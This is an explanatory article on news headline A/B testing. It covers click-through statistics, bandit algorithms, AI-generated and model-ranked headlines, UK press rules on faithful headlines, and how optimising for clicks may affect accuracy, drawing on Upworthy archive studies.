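# AI-written headlines, click testing and accuracy

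## Headline tests and the rule that a headline must match its story

In a headline test, a news site shows different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen groups of visitors, counts the clicks in each group, and normally keeps the headline that drew the most. The industry also calls this A/B testing, and each competing headline is called a variant. Journalists used to write all the variants, but language models now write a growing share, and some of those models learn from the results of earlier tests. A headline is supposed to represent its story fairly as well as attract readers, but a headline test measures only how well it attracts them.

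In a typical newsroom, a writer or editor writes two to five versions of a headline and loads them into testing software, which shows one to each homepage visitor. When one version is far enough ahead, some systems switch every reader to it automatically, while others report the result and let staff choose. Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing*, based this account on interviews with ten people at US publishers and a software vendor. The people in charge of the tool were mostly audience-development staff, social media coordinators and growth editors, who saw their work as separate from editing. All of them tested headlines to get more traffic to stories. The New York Times has given its readers a similar account, which *How the New York Times A/B tests their headlines* (2021) quotes. Half the readers see one headline and half see another for about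 half an hour, and the paper then uses whichever attracted more readers.

### Clicks, reading time and income

Online news sites depend mostly on advertising for income, and *What Makes You CLIC* (Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues, 2025) attributes provocative headlines to that dependence. An advertisement on an article page earns nothing until someone opens the page. Traffic from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites also fell by 33% in the year to November 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. A publisher with fewer visitors has more reason to seek extra clicks from each one already on its homepage.

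The basic measure is the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks on a headline divided by the number of times the site showed it. Rates are low, so a few clicks can decide which headline wins. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reproduces a test from Upworthy, a US site that tested every article it published. The story was about gas drilling in New York. The headline "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" drew 15 clicks from 2,675 showings, a CTR of 0.56%. A variant that described Yoko Ono as "The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking" drew 34 clicks from 2,734 showings, a CTR of 1.24%, which is more than double the rate from only 19 more clicks.

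An engaged click is a click followed by a sustained period of active reading. Chartbeat, which sells audience-measurement and testing software to publishers, sets the minimum at 15 seconds and calls this a "quality click". The threshold also makes commercial sense. AdExchanger's *Chartbeat doubles down on attention* gives the company's own figures, which put the potential for a visitor to see a page's ads at about 28% when the visit lasts under 15 seconds and 60% when it lasts longer.

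### From Upworthy to AI suggestions

The Huffington Post was already testing headlines on live readers in 2009 with an in-house system, as Nieman Lab reported. Upworthy made the method famous. It ran 32,487 tests between January 2013 and April 2015, which Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) later opened to researchers in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. A fault in the random assignment may affect 22% of them, according to the *Author Correction* of 2024. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* recounts how Upworthy and its contemporaries arrived at the style now called clickbait through this testing. Other publishers copied it. In March 2015 Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologised, "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and in 2016 Facebook reduced the reach of such headlines. By then testing had moved into ordinary newsrooms. Chartbeat had launched a tool that took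 reading after the click into account, which Schwartz, in *The Mobile Shift*, presented as a way to find better headlines. In April 2016 The New York Times assigned a two-person team to testing, according to Digiday's *The New York Times is experimenting with mobile-specific headlines*. In March 2023 Ryan Restivo launched YESEO, a free app that uses AI to recommend headlines but does not test them, as the Online Journalism Awards' *YESEO* records. Chartbeat added AI suggestions to its testing tool in 2024. An editor presses a button, reads the suggestions, and adds the acceptable ones to the test. A competing tool, Parse.ly, has a "Write with AI" button beside its list of variants, as WordPress VIP's *Why Headline Testing Matters Now as Your AI Advantage* shows. In a 2024 survey by the Reuters Institute, 16% of UK journalists used AI at least monthly to generate parts of articles such as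 headlines.

### What press codes require

UK publishers that belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), the main press regulator, agree by contract to follow a code maintained by the Editors' Code of Practice Committee (2026). Its first clause requires them to take care not to publish "inaccurate, misleading or distorted information", including "headlines not supported by the text". The wording on headlines dates from January 2016.

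The Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Editors' Codebook* (2026) explains that a headline need not summarise everything in the story, but the text must support any claim the headline makes. Hyperbole is acceptable if readers can recognise it. That defence failed for The Sun's "Queen Backs Brexit" because readers could only take the headline as fact. An accurate article does not excuse an inaccurate headline, and Press Gazette reported that IPSO has upheld complaints even where the text corrected the headline.

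The headline rule concerns faithfulness, the degree to which a story's text supports what its headline says or implies. Faithfulness differs from truth because a headline can be fully faithful to a story that is wrong. The same clause covers wrong stories separately. A computer can attempt to check faithfulness because the check only compares two texts. An entailment score is an automatic estimate of whether a headline follows from the story's text. Research papers often call it an NLI score, for natural language inference.

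### Three ways to get a headline wrong

In an invented example, the boiler at Marsh Lane School fails on a Monday morning, and the head teacher sends 900 pupils home. Lessons resume on Tuesday. Also on Monday, inspectors publish a critical report on the school's maths teaching, after a visit in the spring. The article covers both events and gives the boiler failure as the reason for the closure.

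"Inspectors shut Marsh Lane School" is false, and the article contradicts it.

The headline "Marsh Lane School shuts on day of critical inspection report" is literally true, but most people who see it will conclude that the report closed the school.

Clickbait is the usual name for a headline that draws clicks by exaggerating or holding back what the story says. "Marsh Lane School in meltdown" exaggerates a day without heating. "900 pupils had to leave this school on Monday. The reason may surprise you" holds back why they left. Upworthy's founders had an early success with the second technique when they renamed a video whose caption said only that a man named Zach Wahls was talking about family. They called it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video drew 17 million views, according to *When curiosity gaps backfire*.

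The UK rule doesn't fit clickbait well. "Meltdown" breaches it if readers take the word literally, and probably not otherwise. The headline about the 900 pupils makes almost no claim that the story could fail to support, so an editor who rejects it does so on grounds of taste or trust. Eight of the ten people whom Hagar and Diakopoulos interviewed disliked clickbait or "information gapping", the trade's term for withholding information. Clickbait is also hard to separate from good headlines because the two share features. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) treats the difference as one of degree. The system it describes strengthens the features that engage readers, but the headline must stay faithful to the story and keep its emphasis in proportion.

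Readers, editors and machines each have different material to check a headline against, so they are likely to miss different problems. A reader on a homepage has only the headline. They can see the teasing style of the 900-pupils version at once, but nothing in "Inspectors shut Marsh Lane School" shows that it is false until they open the article. Upworthy's tests recorded about 8.2 million clicks from 538 million showings, or 1.5%, so few people who noticed a false headline there would have learned it was false unless they already knew the story. Even a reader who clicks may not notice that the inspection-report headline is misleading, because every fact in it is in the article.

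Of the three, the editor is best placed to catch all these headlines, because an editor knows the story and can guess what people will infer. It is less certain that editors do catch them. In the newsrooms that Hagar and Diakopoulos studied, editors could veto a variant for being factually wrong or missing the point of the story. But the interviewees treated every variant that reached a test as a valid version of the story, and gave no special thought to the framing that a test might favour. Ten interviews, mostly with the people who ran the tools, can't show how editors behave in general, but they suggest where a headline like the inspection-report one would get through.

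An entailment score should flag "Inspectors shut Marsh Lane School", because the article gives another cause. It will tend to pass the inspection-report headline, because each part follows from the text and readers infer the false part themselves. It will also tend to pass the 900-pupils headline, which makes no claim to check. A different kind of program can learn to recognise clickbait by its style. Anđelić and colleagues collected Croatian headlines from a 20-year period, nearly half of which contained clickbait, and found that a smaller model trained for the task detected it better than general-purpose language models did. Such a detector is likely to miss a false headline that is plainly worded.

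### Goodhart's law

Publishers want readers to come away well informed and return the next day. A newsroom can't measure that in half an hour, so it measures clicks. Clicks are a proxy metric, a quantity that people measure and optimise because the real goal is harder to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that such a measure tends to stop tracking the goal once people optimise for it.

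Clicks are a reasonable starting proxy for a headline's quality. ProPublica's *Breaking the Black Box* describes a comparison in which the headline "Life after a plague destroyed his world" lost heavily to "Thirteen of his family died from Ebola. He lived." The second version drew about 11 times as many readers, and it is also more informative. But a headline can gain clicks by being clear, by being about something people care about, or by promising more than the story delivers, and the click count doesn't show which of these caused the gain.

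Suppose, for illustration, that one headline variant in ten misleads. If misleading variants attract no more clicks than the others, one winner in ten will mislead, the same as with no test. If instead a misleading variant wins whenever the test includes one, the chance that a misleading headline wins is 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* variants, which is 19% for two variants and 41% for five. This chance rises even though writers produce misleading variants at the same rate, because a test with more variants is more likely to include one. If readers have learned to avoid misleading headlines, testing improves accuracy. The effect of testing therefore depends on whether misleading headlines draw more clicks, and by how much.

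Headline tests also change how people write headlines. One interviewee told Hagar and Diakopoulos that some reporters admitted to deliberately writing "very clickbaity" headlines because winning the test earned their story a better position on the site.

Counting only engaged clicks helps with part of this. A reader who opens the 900-pupils story, sees the word "boiler" and leaves at once will not be counted. But someone who opens the inspection-report story may read for longer than 15 seconds, looking for a connection between the report and the closure that isn't there. Reading time is a better proxy than clicks, but still an imperfect one. *Preference-based learning for news headline recommendation* (2025), which cites Goodhart, proposes a method that learns from comparisons between pairs of headlines instead of raw engagement figures, to avoid over-optimising on them. That deals with the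 distortion from a few hugely popular posts, but paired comparisons, like click counts, don't account for accuracy unless someone adds it as a criterion.

Headline testing illustrates the law unusually clearly because people record clicks much more thoroughly than accuracy. Chartbeat's software can pick a winner after 20 minutes. The Upworthy archive records how often each of 150,817 variants was shown and clicked, but not whether the headline was fair to its story. Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* compares AI-assisted headlines with others on wins, click-through rate, engagement and engaged clicks, but doesn't measure accuracy either. Newsrooms do care about accuracy. Amy Mitchell, executive director of the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, writes in a note to Dungee's *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* (2026) that early uses of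 AI in news tended to have 100% accuracy as the goal. Dungee reports that researchers have paid little attention to how news organisations evaluate these tools. In headline testing, accuracy depends on an editor's veto, which doesn't produce a number to compare with the clicks.

Click tests don't measure whether a headline is accurate, and this matters more once past results shape new headlines. In a preview of its 2024 products, Chartbeat promised a model that would learn from a site's own headline tests and suggest headlines similar to earlier winners. If a headline won its test by misleading readers, the model would learn to suggest others like it. Repeated over many rounds, this could produce accuracy drift, a rise in the share of headlines that misstate their stories or mislead readers about them, even as every figure on the newsroom's dashboard improved.

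## How a test picks the winning headline

A headline test starts when an editor enters the variants. *How Headline Testing works* (Radke, 2025) describes the steps in Parse.ly's tool, which accepts up to ten variants, including the headline already on the page. When someone visits, a script finds that headline, picks a variant and displays it in the same place. The script saves the choice in the visitor's browser, so they see the same wording if they come back. The tool counts a showing when the visitor first sees the variant and a click when they first click on it.

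Because chance decides who sees which headline, the groups should be alike in every other way. The suspected fault in Upworthy's random assignment would have meant that chance no longer decided this between June 2013 and January 2014. A cache, which stores ready-made pages to cope with heavy traffic, seems to have served one variant at a time, so the headline people saw depended on when they visited. Matias and colleagues advise researchers studying causes to leave out all tests from those months.

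At Upworthy, editors watched the running totals and ended the test when they felt they had enough information. Their screen showed a figure labelled "significance", but former staff told Matias and colleagues that it compared a variant with variants from earlier tests and was unrelated to statistical significance. Editors who disliked the result could write new variants and test again. Otherwise they chose a headline, usually the leader, and the whole site showed it from then on.

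Stopping a test as soon as a result looks good produces more false winners. Suppose two headlines are equally attractive, and an editor declares a winner if the difference passes the usual 5% threshold for significance. An editor who checks once, at the end, will wrongly declare a winner 5% of the time. Checking ten times at even intervals and stopping at the first significant result raises that to about 19%. Statisticians have developed corrections for continuous monitoring. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026) tried a corrected method on simulated tests built from Upworthy's data. The method found roughly 1,900 real effects over 18 months, within 30% of the total for a method given the true effects in advance.

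### Nineteen clicks against twenty-six

*Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) compares two Upworthy headlines for a story about the death penalty. "$3 Million Is What It Takes For A State To Legally Kill Someone" drew 19 clicks from 3,017 showings, a click-through rate of 0.63%. The other headline said that the execution of innocent people was reason enough to end the death penalty, and ended with "But This?" It drew 26 clicks from 2,974 showings, or 0.87%. Sudhir's slide attributes the 38% higher rate to framing but doesn't include a significance test.

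To run one, start by assuming that the headlines are equally attractive. The best estimate of their shared CTR is then 45 clicks from 5,991 showings, or 0.75%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce between two groups of this size, is

√(0.0075 × 0.9925 × (1/3,017 + 1/2,974)) ≈ 0.0022.

The observed gap is 0.0024, so z, the gap divided by its standard error, is about 1.1. Two equally attractive headlines would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 27% of the time (p ≈ 0.27), so chance could easily explain the result. The data are also compatible with the second headline being better by nearly 0.7 percentage points or worse by 0.2, so they don't show that the headlines are equal.

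Results like this are common. Ye and colleagues compared 140,655 pairs of Upworthy headlines from the same tests, and only 28% differed significantly at the 5% level. The Yoko Ono headline on gas drilling clearly beat the weakest variant in its test (p = 0.009), but its lead over the runner-up narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

The groups were too small. Suppose a newsroom wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in CTR from 1.5% to 1.8%, which would be a useful 20% gain. The number of showings it needs for each variant is

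(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.015 × 0.985 + 0.018 × 0.982) / 0.003² ≈ 28,000,

where 1.96 is the cut-off for 5% significance and 0.84 comes from the 80% target. Upworthy's variants averaged 3,569 showings. A test of that size would detect this rise about 17% of the time, and could reliably detect only a jump from 1.5% to about 2.4%.

An editor who has to publish something can still reasonably choose the headline that is ahead. At 3,569 showings each, the better of those two headlines would be ahead about 84% of the time. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) defines the loss from a wrong choice, called regret, as the true rate of the best option minus the true rate of the chosen one. In the paper's simulations, picking the option with the highest measured result kept regret low. Mistakes are most likely when the options are nearly equal, and the loss is then small. A small test can therefore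 be a decent way to choose a headline even if it is poor evidence about what makes headlines work.

### Moving readers while the test runs

An ordinary test keeps showing readers a weak headline until it ends, which is a serious drawback when a story goes stale within a day or two. A bandit algorithm shifts readers towards the leading headline while the test is still running. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because a gambler with several machines must also choose between playing the best one so far and trying the others. Chartbeat and Parse.ly both use a version called Thompson sampling.

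For each variant, the software keeps a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of the variant's true CTR. Two numbers set the curve's shape, and in Parse.ly's tool these are the number of clicks (alpha) and the number of showings without a click (beta). The curve centres on alpha / (alpha + beta), the share of showings that got a click, and narrows as showings accumulate. For each visitor, the algorithm draws one random value from each variant's curve, shows the variant with the highest draw, and then updates the counts.

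For the death-penalty pair, the curves are Beta(19, 2,998) and Beta(26, 2,948). They overlap a lot, but the draw from the second is higher about 86% of the time, so about 86% of the next visitors would see the second headline. If its lead were due to luck, its CTR would probably fall as more people saw it, and the algorithm would show the first headline more often.

Chartbeat gives each headline a percentage that represents both its share of visitors and the confidence that it is better. A headline wins when it reaches 95%, and everyone then sees it, so the death-penalty test, at 86%, would still be running. Parse.ly's scale rates 86% as "fair", which Radke describes as worth considering with editorial judgement.

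Chartbeat also has a rule for close contests, which it calls soft convergence. After 20 minutes, the leading headline wins if the software calculates with 95% confidence that no variant is better by a margin of 25%. This avoids endless tests between similar headlines, but the winner may have done only about as well as the others, and a very small advantage or luck can decide which wording every later reader sees.

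### LOLA: predictions plus live readers

A bandit starts with no information about the variants, so it shows bad ones to some early readers. People are little help in screening these out beforehand. When Ye and colleagues showed survey respondents pairs of headlines with clearly different click-through rates, the respondents picked the winner no more often than they would have by chance.

Ye and colleagues designed LOLA to start the bandit with predictions from a click model, which estimates how many clicks a headline would get. They built the click model by further training Llama-3, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on past Upworthy results. On its own, the click model identified the top headline in 47% of tests, compared with 33% for random guessing.

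LOLA treats each prediction as if it were the result of about 1,000 earlier showings. If the model predicts a CTR of 1.5%, the variant starts with 15 imaginary clicks. Suppose it then gets one real click from 200 showings. Its raw CTR is 0.5%, but its combined estimate is (1 + 15) / (200 + 1,000), or 1.3%. If its raw CTR is still 0.5% after 10,000 real showings, the estimate falls to 0.6%, because the real showings now far outnumber the imaginary ones.

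LOLA then adds a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for variants that few readers have seen, and shows the next reader the variant with the highest total. This rule is an upper confidence bound, an alternative to Thompson sampling that needs no random draws. LOLA calculates each variant's total twice, with and without the prediction, and uses the lower figure, so a weak headline with an inflated prediction loses its advantage sooner.

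In simulations where readers clicked at the rates in Upworthy's records, LOLA's advantage depended on traffic. With 50 showings per headline, it got 8.7% more clicks than an ordinary test and about as many as using the model's pick without testing. With 1,000 showings per headline, it got about 5% more than either. Its lead over a plain bandit shrank from 7% to 2%, because a bandit with enough readers no longer needs the model's predictions to get started.

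Click models have improved since. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained another 8-billion-parameter model on Upworthy's clicks, and it picked the winner in 86.5% of clearly separated pairs. When asked which headline it would click, the same model scored 54%, and Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 72%. Picking the top headline of a whole test remained hard, at 46% to 47%. Whole tests include the close contests that the pairs leave out. The recorded winner of a close contest depends partly on luck, so even a perfect model of readers would miss some.

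One of their pairs gives an idea of what such a model learns. "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a CTR of 1.20%, against 0.27% for a headline that named Batman and his PTSD. The trained model correctly chose the headline that withheld the name. LOLA also optimizes for clicks, so both the prediction and the live test favor whatever readers click on.

### Why winners look better than they are

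A headline can top a test because it is good, because it was lucky, or both. Picking the top result favours lucky headlines, so the winner's measured CTR is on average higher than its true CTR, an effect called the winner's curse. Berman and colleagues explain it with Jensen's inequality, which implies that, for two variants, the expected value of the higher measured rate is at least as large as the higher true rate. It is larger whenever luck could change which variant comes first.

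The effect is large at Upworthy's scale. If four identical headlines each have a true CTR of 1.5% and are shown 3,569 times, chance will spread their measured rates with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. The highest of the four will on average be 1.03 standard deviations above the true rate, so the winner will appear to have a CTR of 1.71%, which is 14% too high. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) notes that the bias grows with sampling noise and is typically worse when true effects are small, as they are in most headline tests.

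This affects the figures publishers see. Chartbeat calculates a "CTR increase" by dividing the winner's CTR by the original headline's and subtracting one, then averages the result over the past week's tests. Unless something corrects for selection, that average will overstate the extra traffic. A bandit algorithm can add to the overstatement because it shows the original less often after an unlucky start, which gives the original's measured CTR less chance to recover.

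Publishers can correct for this by pulling each measured rate towards the average of all the variants. In the version that Berman and colleagues test, the share of a variant's lead that survives is

real variance / (real variance + noise variance),

where real variance measures how much the variants' true rates differ. If real differences and noise are equally large, half the lead disappears. Another option is to choose the winner with half the readers and measure it on the other half, at the cost of a noisier choice.

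Testing more variants makes the winner's result more extreme, both because of real differences between headlines and because of chance. Poynter reported early Chartbeat data from 10,000 tests, in which the winner of a two-way test did about 25% better, while the winner of a six-way test did 2.6 times better than the average variant.

### What selection does to accuracy

The earlier example of one misleading variant in ten took as its worst case that a misleading variant always wins. To allow for a looser link between clicks and inaccuracy, give each variant a score for click appeal and a score for inaccuracy, both in standard deviations from the average variant for that story. Assume that the two scores are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes their relationship, with correlation *r*. Then a variant's inaccuracy is

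inaccuracy = *r* × appeal + a remainder unrelated to appeal.

The test picks the variant with the highest appeal. Because the remainder is unrelated to appeal, it averages zero among winners, just as it does among all variants. What is left is

expected inaccuracy of the winner = *r* × expected highest appeal among *n* variants.

The expected highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve rises quickly at first as *n* grows, then more slowly. The table shows the resulting values for a weak correlation in each direction. It also gives the approximate share of winners that would be misleading if the most inaccurate tenth of all variants were counted as misleading.

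| Variants | Expected highest appeal | Winner's inaccuracy, *r* = 0.2 | Winner's inaccuracy, *r* = −0.2 | Misleading winners, *r* = 0.2 | Misleading winners, *r* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | −0.11 | 12% | 8% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.21 | −0.21 | 14% | 7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | −0.31 | 16% | 5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 21% | 3% |

If *r* is zero, 10% of winners mislead, no matter how many variants are tested. If *r* is 0.2, a correlation too weak for an editor to notice from day to day, going from two variants to a hundred raises the share of misleading winners from 12% to 21%. If *r* is −0.2, the same increase makes winners more accurate. Researchers have some evidence on the sign of *r*, but it is not very direct.

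Noise weakens the effect in both directions, because a test that picks partly at random selects less strongly for any trait. If real differences make up a share *s* of the variance in measured CTRs, the winner's expected inaccuracy is multiplied by √*s*. If true differences follow a bell curve, the fact that 28% of Upworthy pairs differed significantly suggests that *s* was roughly 0.7, which would cut the effect by about a sixth.

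Noise also limits the benefit of adding variants when the number of readers is fixed. A typical Upworthy test split about 14,000 showings among about four variants. On the same assumptions, its winner would have a true appeal about 0.86 standard deviations above average. Splitting those readers evenly among ten variants raises the figure to 1.07. Splitting them among a hundred lowers it to about 0.73, because each variant gets only around 140 showings and two clicks, so the winner is chosen mostly by luck. A bandit would do better by dropping weak variants early, but it would still have too few readers.

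Language models make headline variants very easy to produce, so a newsroom that used to test three could easily test ten. In a live test, traffic limits how many more it can compare. A click model removes that limit because it can score thousands of candidates without showing any to readers, but its own errors then influence the choice. Whether choosing from more headlines harms accuracy depends on *r*.

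The calculation simplifies in ways that could matter. A hundred variants from one model may be close paraphrases of each other, and so act like far fewer independent draws. The bell curve is also an approximation. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) found that the true effects in Upworthy's tests include more extreme values than a normal distribution would predict, so the best of many variants may stand out by more than the table implies. The relationship between clicks and accuracy may also not be a straight line. Clear, accurate headlines could beat dull ones across most of the range while the few most-clicked headlines were misleading, and a single correlation would not show this pattern.

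### What to count instead of clicks

A newsroom can change *r* by changing what the test counts. The invented Marsh Lane School headlines show how much this helps. In that story, a boiler failure closed the school on the day of a critical inspection report.

A fault can lower a headline's CTR only if readers notice and dislike it before they click, as with the teasing style of the 900-pupils headline. CTR gives no reason to reject "Inspectors shut Marsh Lane School".

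Counting engaged clicks also lowers the scores of headlines that disappoint readers quickly, such as the 900-pupils and "meltdown" ones, but a teasing headline can still win if it attracts enough clicks. In an example from Chartbeat, a headline has a CTR of 1.12% and 83% of those who click stay for at least 15 seconds, which gives 0.93 engaged clicks per 100 showings. A teasing rival with a CTR of 1.6% would beat it even if only 60% of its readers stayed. Ranking headlines by the percentage who stay would reverse the order, but could favour a dull headline that attracts a few devoted readers.

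Reading time can also help judge a headline. *Stop Clickbait* (2016) recounts that Facebook announced in 2014 that it would use time spent on a story, along with the ratio of clicks to shares, to find and remove clickbait. In a headline test, every variant leads to the same article, so differences in reading time come from who clicked and what they expected. Using reading time penalises headlines that promise something the article doesn't deliver, but it can also reward a headline that keeps confused readers searching the article.

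Both measures are also noisy, because they depend on the few people who click. The average Upworthy variant got about 54 clicks. With groups that small, a fall from 83% to 73% in the share of readers who stay could easily be due to chance.

Return visits are the measure closest to what publishers want, and a test that used them could count against a headline any inaccuracy that readers discover and resent, including the false claim about inspectors. The best evidence comes from large platforms. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts, who agreed that short tests usually point in the same direction as long ones. At Netflix, decisions after two weeks matched decisions after two months in 95% of cases. Content quality was one of the exceptions. Facebook gave some users a feed with fewer of its quality measures, and removing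 the ones against clickbait and ad-filled sites had the largest impact. Those users were more active than others by most metrics after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) also concludes that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back, and that adding signals of quality keeps more of them.

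Those experiments changed what people saw for months. A headline test changes one line for half an hour, among dozens of other headlines, so nobody could trace a reader's return months later to it. A newsroom could measure the effect by splitting readers into two groups for several months and showing one group the headlines that won click tests and the other the headlines its editors preferred. This would help it evaluate its policy on headlines, but wouldn't show which headline to choose for a particular story.

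The headline that wrongly implies the inspection report closed the school would probably do well on all four measures, because the readers it misleads have no reason to leave early or stay away. None of the measures covers people who believe a false headline and never click.

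## What kinds of headline win, and whether they are less accurate

To measure *r*, the correlation between a headline's click appeal and its inaccuracy, researchers would need a large set of headline tests in which someone had also checked every variant against its story. They have analysed well over 150,000 tests of human-written headlines, but mostly by counting words and clicks. The results show which kinds of wording win. Whether that wording also misleads is a separate question, and the answer depends on the feature.

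### The Upworthy archive

Much of this research uses the Upworthy Research Archive, which contains 32,487 tests and 150,817 variants. Upworthy tested "packages", which combined a headline with an image and sometimes a short excerpt. Matias and colleagues could not supply the images, but the archive records which variants shared one, so researchers can compare headlines that appeared with the same image. Ye and colleagues removed the tests that varied the image, which left 17,681.

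The archive holds the opening of each story but not the full text. Upworthy's writers mostly repackaged material they found online, so anyone checking a headline's accuracy would often have to track down the original. Editors also commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and tested only the most promising, so the archive contains few plain ones.

The archive team first released 4,873 tests, which researchers used to form hypotheses. Researchers got the remaining tests only after reviewers had accepted their plans, which made it hard to pick out flattering results afterwards. Two of the main studies followed this procedure.

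The correction by Matias and colleagues says that the suspected fault in Upworthy's random assignment may affect 7,004 tests. Seven research teams repeated their analyses without those tests, and Matias (2024) reports that no finding changed materially. He adds that a result based on more than 25,000 tests would be hard to overturn with a few thousand more.

### Negative words

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 53,699 headlines from 12,448 Upworthy tests, filtered from about 105,000 headlines in 22,743 tests. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story, adjusting for length and reading difficulty. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

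Those percentages are relative. Starting from the average CTR of 1.39%, one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, which is about three extra clicks per 10,000 showings. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, words linked to sadness drew more clicks, words linked to fear drew fewer, and the result for anger was inconclusive. The effect of negative words was strongest in stories about government and the economy.

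Upworthy randomly assigned readers to headlines, but its tests don't isolate the effect of negative words, because an editor who makes a headline gloomier usually changes other things as well. In one test, a headline asking readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a click-through rate of 0.92%. Its rival, "12 Minutes. If You Support Our Troops, Sacrifice at Least That Much To Them", had a rate of 0.21%. The winner is more negative, but it is also the only one that reveals the subject.

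A negative headline can be accurate. When Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, ended, Upworthy tested "WOW: Supreme Court Have Made Millions Of Us Very, Very Happy" against a prediction that people would soon be "Embarrassed As Hell It Even Existed". The story could support either the cheerful headline or the scathing one.

Negative wording misleads when it makes an event sound worse than it was or blames the wrong party. Rony (2025), in *When News Headlines Go Wrong*, gives the example "Amazon Workers Left In Tears After Boss Lays Everyone Off". The workers worked for a separate company that made deliveries for Amazon. The tears may have been real, but the word "Amazon" is misleading, and no list of emotional words would flag it.

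### Simple words

Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, studied 7,371 tests from The Washington Post and 22,664 from Upworthy. They scored each headline's simplicity based on its use of common words, readability, informal style and length, then compared the simplest and most complex headlines in each test. A bigger gap in simplicity went with a bigger gap in CTR, but the correlation was only 0.055 at the Post and 0.022 at Upworthy.

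Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation they account for, which is 0.3% at the Post and 0.05% at Upworthy. Shulman and colleagues argue that even a tiny gain matters on a site with about 70 million visitors a month. ScienceBlog's *Simple headlines attract more online news readers* said the most-clicked headlines "almost always" scored higher for simplicity, a much stronger claim than these correlations support.

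Simple wording need not be less accurate, and it may help readers understand the story. But a headline can become less accurate if an editor simplifies it by cutting a qualifier such as "may" or "in mice". Sometimes the simpler version also makes a different claim. The Post tested "Are Meghan and Harry spilling royal tea to Oprah? Don't bet on it." against "Meghan and Harry are talking to Oprah. Here's why they shouldn't say too much." The second scored higher for simplicity and won, but it argues that the couple should reveal little, whereas the first predicts that they will. Which is more faithful depends on the article, and neither the simplicity score nor the click count measures that.

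Shulman and colleagues also asked professional writers, many of them current or former journalists, to pick the winner in six pairs of Post headlines. On average they got half right, as they would have by guessing. An editor who lets a slightly misleading variant into a test therefore can't assume it will lose.

### Small effects, and winners that change

*Linguistic effects on news headline success* compares 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines, each pair from the same story with the same image. The table converts the study's main results into the chance that a headline with a given feature beats one without it, if their other measured features are alike. The last column is an interpretation, because the study didn't examine accuracy.

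| Feature | Chance of winning | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "I", "me" or "my" | 56% | The writer's reaction can replace the facts |
| "He", "she" or "it" | 55% | It can hide who or what the story is about |
| A negative word | 54% | It can exaggerate, or simply describe bad news |
| "A" or "an" | 53% | It can make one case sound typical |
| "They" or "them" | 52% | It can hide who the story is about |
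| More characters than its rival | 52% | No obvious way; there is more room for detail |
| "We", "us" or "our" | 46% | It can suggest that a story affects everyone |

With all its features combined, the statistical model picked the winner in 54.4% of pairs. It did better when one headline had clearly beaten the other, but its accuracy never rose above 58.3%.

Readability had no significant effect in these pairs, although Shulman and colleagues found a small one in the same archive. The difference may be partly because the pairs recorded only which headline was easier to read, not by how much. In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky used Upworthy's tests to check a wide range of advice from psychology and the media industry. The kinds of wording the advice covered did affect clicks, but sometimes in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

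*Anticipating Attention* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde, 2021) analyzed 140,918 English-language headline tests from 293 sites, selected from about a million tests that publishers ran with Chartbeat between 2015 and 2020. In each selected test, the software had found a clear winner. Shorter headlines did slightly better on these sites, whereas longer ones had done better at Upworthy. A model trained on the wording and some information about the site picked the winner in 61% of two-headline tests, 47% of three-headline tests and 40% of four-headline tests.

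Repeating a test with the same headlines often produced a different winner. Hagar and colleagues found 4,698 cases in which publishers had tested the same set of headlines more than once, sometimes on several sites in the same group. The winner changed in 26% of cases with two headlines and 44% with four. Some of these changes were due to luck, and some to a different audience or a different moment in the news. They limit how consistently testing can favour any trait, including inaccuracy.

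The median winner in these tests had a click-through rate 23% above the average for its test. Part of that margin is due to chance (the winner's curse), but the margin is still far larger than the 2.3% gain from a negative word. Much of what makes a headline win must therefore come from something other than the simple features researchers have counted. One likely factor is what the headline claims, which can be false.

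### Headlines that withhold information

*Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025), a study of Spanish news, defines clickbait as deliberately leaving out part of the information to make readers curious. *Learning to Identify Ambiguous and Misleading News Headlines* (2017) uses the word more broadly, but judges separately whether a headline is "ambiguous" (conceals key information) and whether it is "misleading" (exaggerates or distorts the facts). The distinction matters for *r* because a headline can withhold information without misstating anything.

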